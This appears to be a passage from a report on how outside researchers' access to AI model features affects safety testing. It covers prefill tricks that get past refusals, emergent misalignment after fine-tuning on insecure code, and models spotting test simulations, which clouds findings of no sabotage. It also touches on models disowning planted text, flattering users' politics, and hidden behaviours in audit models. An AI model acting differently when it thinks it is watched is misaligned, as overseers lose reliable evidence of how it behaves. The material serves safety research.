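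The misalignment also appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it in the open models by stopping early, while keeping an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task. They could not do this with GPT-4o because they had no access to copies of the model from partway through training, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of its usual value, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. They concluded that careful training makes the problem avoidable. This is less true for medical data, where early stopping prevented the spread to untruthful answers in only 67% of cases, and a business would also have to know to look for the problem.

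*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared closed and open models and found that alignment fell in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models after training on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found that all of them became less coherent after fine-tuning, and two lost more than five percentage points of general ability. Some answers that look less aligned may therefore come from a model that has become less coherent or less capable.

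OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, which will end this kind of work there, although some of it can continue for longer on Microsoft's service with models of the same generation. Nobody outside OpenAI can use a public fine-tuning service to check whether GPT-6 behaves the same way.

### Looking past the refusal

A tester learns little from a refusal about what the model would otherwise have written. The model might be unable to answer, or refusal training might only have made it unlikely to start an answer it could complete. The tester can find out which by writing the first few words of the model's response. Qi and colleagues used this method to show how much Llama-2's refusals depended on their opening tokens.

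Testers also use prefills to study a model's preferences and hidden behaviour. Wang and colleagues studied whether models notice text they did not write. In one experiment, they used Claude Opus 4.5, which normally preferred independent video games to blockbusters, and started its answer with about 25 words praising blockbusters. Claude finished the thought, then wrote that it preferred independent games. Whether a model follows the prefill or returns to its usual view is evidence of how firmly it holds that view. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with deliberately hidden behaviours, can give an AI auditor a prefill tool that forces a model's reply to begin with chosen words, so the auditor can look for behaviour the model does not reveal when asked.

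The removal of partial-turn prefill has already prevented researchers from repeating some published tests. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has one model test another in simulated situations. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) started with the 181 situations published with Petri's second version. They dropped 32, eight of them (only about 4% of the collection) because newer models do not support partial prefill. Three of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and one worked at Anthropic, yet they did not use special access to restore the missing tests, possibly because they preferred a method that others could repeat.

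Ahlqvist and colleagues also found a way to do without logprobs. One version of their method used logprobs to judge how realistic a simulated situation seemed to the model. Another asked the model to choose the more realistic of two situations and worked about as well.

Anthropic kept partial-turn prefill for its own tests. Its system card for Opus 4.6 explains that its automated auditor could still use the feature because it had "some modest additional value" in getting the model to describe itself. However, Anthropic told the model that scored the tests to disregard the resulting behaviour on many measures, since customers could no longer produce it. The card reports how Opus 4.6 responds to full-turn prefills but gives no equivalent score for partial-turn ones. These exclusions are reasonable in a measure of misuse, but partial-turn prefill is the most informative case for testing how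 deep the model's safety training goes, and outsiders cannot run that test themselves.

Prefill tests have also become less reliable because a model may recognise text it did not write. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written earlier replies that described serious misconduct, and in 88% of cases it correctly answered that it had not. The researchers had no genuine examples of such misconduct for comparison, so some of these answers may reflect a general tendency to disown bad behaviour. Even so, a good result is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the planted reply.

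### The case for wider access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, the ability to send requests and read answers. Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but give little assurance that one doesn't, because a model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try. They also test the model and its filters together, so an auditor may not know which one produced a refusal.

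Probabilities help auditors search for failures more efficiently, fine-tuning can uncover abilities that safety training has hidden, and access to internal activity sometimes lets auditors look for the cause of a fault directly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box tests can only collect instances of this. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity would be much stronger evidence than black-box tests can provide that the model does not adjust its answers to them.

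*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight than Casper and colleagues do on the advantages of black-box access. Auditors can use the same method on any model, the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and it carries less risk than stronger access. But the paper treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

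Wider access has risks, since the same logprobs that help an auditor measure a model's abilities also helped researchers work out the width of GPT-3.5. Developers could argue that vetted access would give researchers most of the benefit while keeping the features away from attackers. Casper and colleagues would accept much of this. They suggest research APIs that let auditors run tests without copying the weights, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and contracts like those in financial auditing. They compare on-site access to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors.

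For tests of dangerous abilities, vetted access can be better than what the public lost. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes giving evaluators a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse, so they do not need a prefill to get past refusals. However, evaluators cannot use this model to measure how easily someone could undo the released model's refusals, so it replaces only some prefill and fine-tuning tests.

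Vetting also limits who can make an unexpected discovery. Betley and colleagues could upload a file of insecure code without asking OpenAI to approve the project. A researcher with broad vetted access might have found the same effect, but auditors restricted to an agreed list of tests probably would not have.

### What vetted researchers get

The reply depends on whether suitable access exists. The table summarises several access arrangements, including those described in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

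| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What they get | Features removed from the public API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment | Free API credits | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic institutions, other research organisations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months | None mentioned |
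| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Faculty and postdoctoral researchers in seven scientific fields who have published in the past three years | ChatGPT | None mentioned |
| UK AI Security Institute's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 | The institute, by arrangement with Anthropic | An early version of the model, tested over three working days | Not stated |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | External evaluators of models from companies that sign the code | "Appropriate" access, for at least 20 business days in most cases | Not specified |

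The companies' programmes mainly make existing access cheaper. OpenAI's credits are for its publicly available models, and it particularly encourages applications from researchers with little money or institutional support. The credits help people who could not otherwise afford the work, but they do not restore logprobs to a model that no longer returns them. In 2025, Anthropic said it could not offer nonpublic or experimental models through its programme.

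Anthropic's programme has one useful exception, which is that the company invited researchers to request continued access to Claude Opus 4.1 when it retired the model in August 2026. Opus 4.1 came out before Anthropic removed partial-turn prefill, so researchers who get access may be able to repeat older prefill experiments on the original model, though they still cannot run them on its successors.

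Government testers can see models before the public does. The UK AI Security Institute chose its own tests for Opus 4.6 and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. It also found that the model could tell the institute's simulations from real conversations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5, which makes the lack of sabotage attempts harder to interpret. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether the institute could use prefills, logprobs or fine-tuning. But when four of the institute's staff studied prefill awareness with Wang and colleagues, the team searched OpenRouter, which is open to any customer, for models that accepted prefills.

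The EU code comes closer to requiring developers to give evaluators access, but it leaves the word "appropriate" largely undefined. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access to match each. Their middle level, which they suggest for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, includes logprobs and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. This is currently only the researchers' interpretation, but if regulators adopted it, evaluators would regain two of the features that the public has lost.

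Evaluators often get less time than the code recommends. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but have little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Fine-tuning experiments would be especially hard to fit in because they involve preparing data, training several versions and comparing the results.

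### How far open-weight models can stand in

Researchers who have a model's weights can use all three features without anyone's permission, and can also study its internal activity. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended OpenAI's research on GPT-4o's internal activity to four open-weight models. The researchers again found internal patterns linked to misaligned characters, and strengthening individual patterns made an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers. They then searched a million web documents from a public training collection for text that activated these patterns, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's customers could not have done this with GPT-4o, even when they could fine-tune it.

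Open models are therefore good substitutes for studying how a problem arises, but less useful for predicting whether a particular closed model has it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, two of 12 open models consistently became misaligned after training on insecure code, and the result depended on the subject of the training data as well as the model. In earlier work they cite, Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Researchers could not safely infer from these results how GPT-6 would respond.

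Some open models are also too large for an ordinary computer. The two that most consistently showed the effect have 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, but researchers can rent access to models of this size. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned its Qwen models through Tinker, a commercial training service, much as earlier researchers had used OpenAI's. If Tinker withdrew a feature, researchers could move the same weights elsewhere.

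Open weights also help customers detect silent changes, but only in the open models themselves. Most of the changes Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in open-weight models hosted by other companies. A customer who doubts such a provider can run the published weights and compare the outputs, allowing for differences in hardware. Customers of a closed model can't make this comparison because they don't have its weights.
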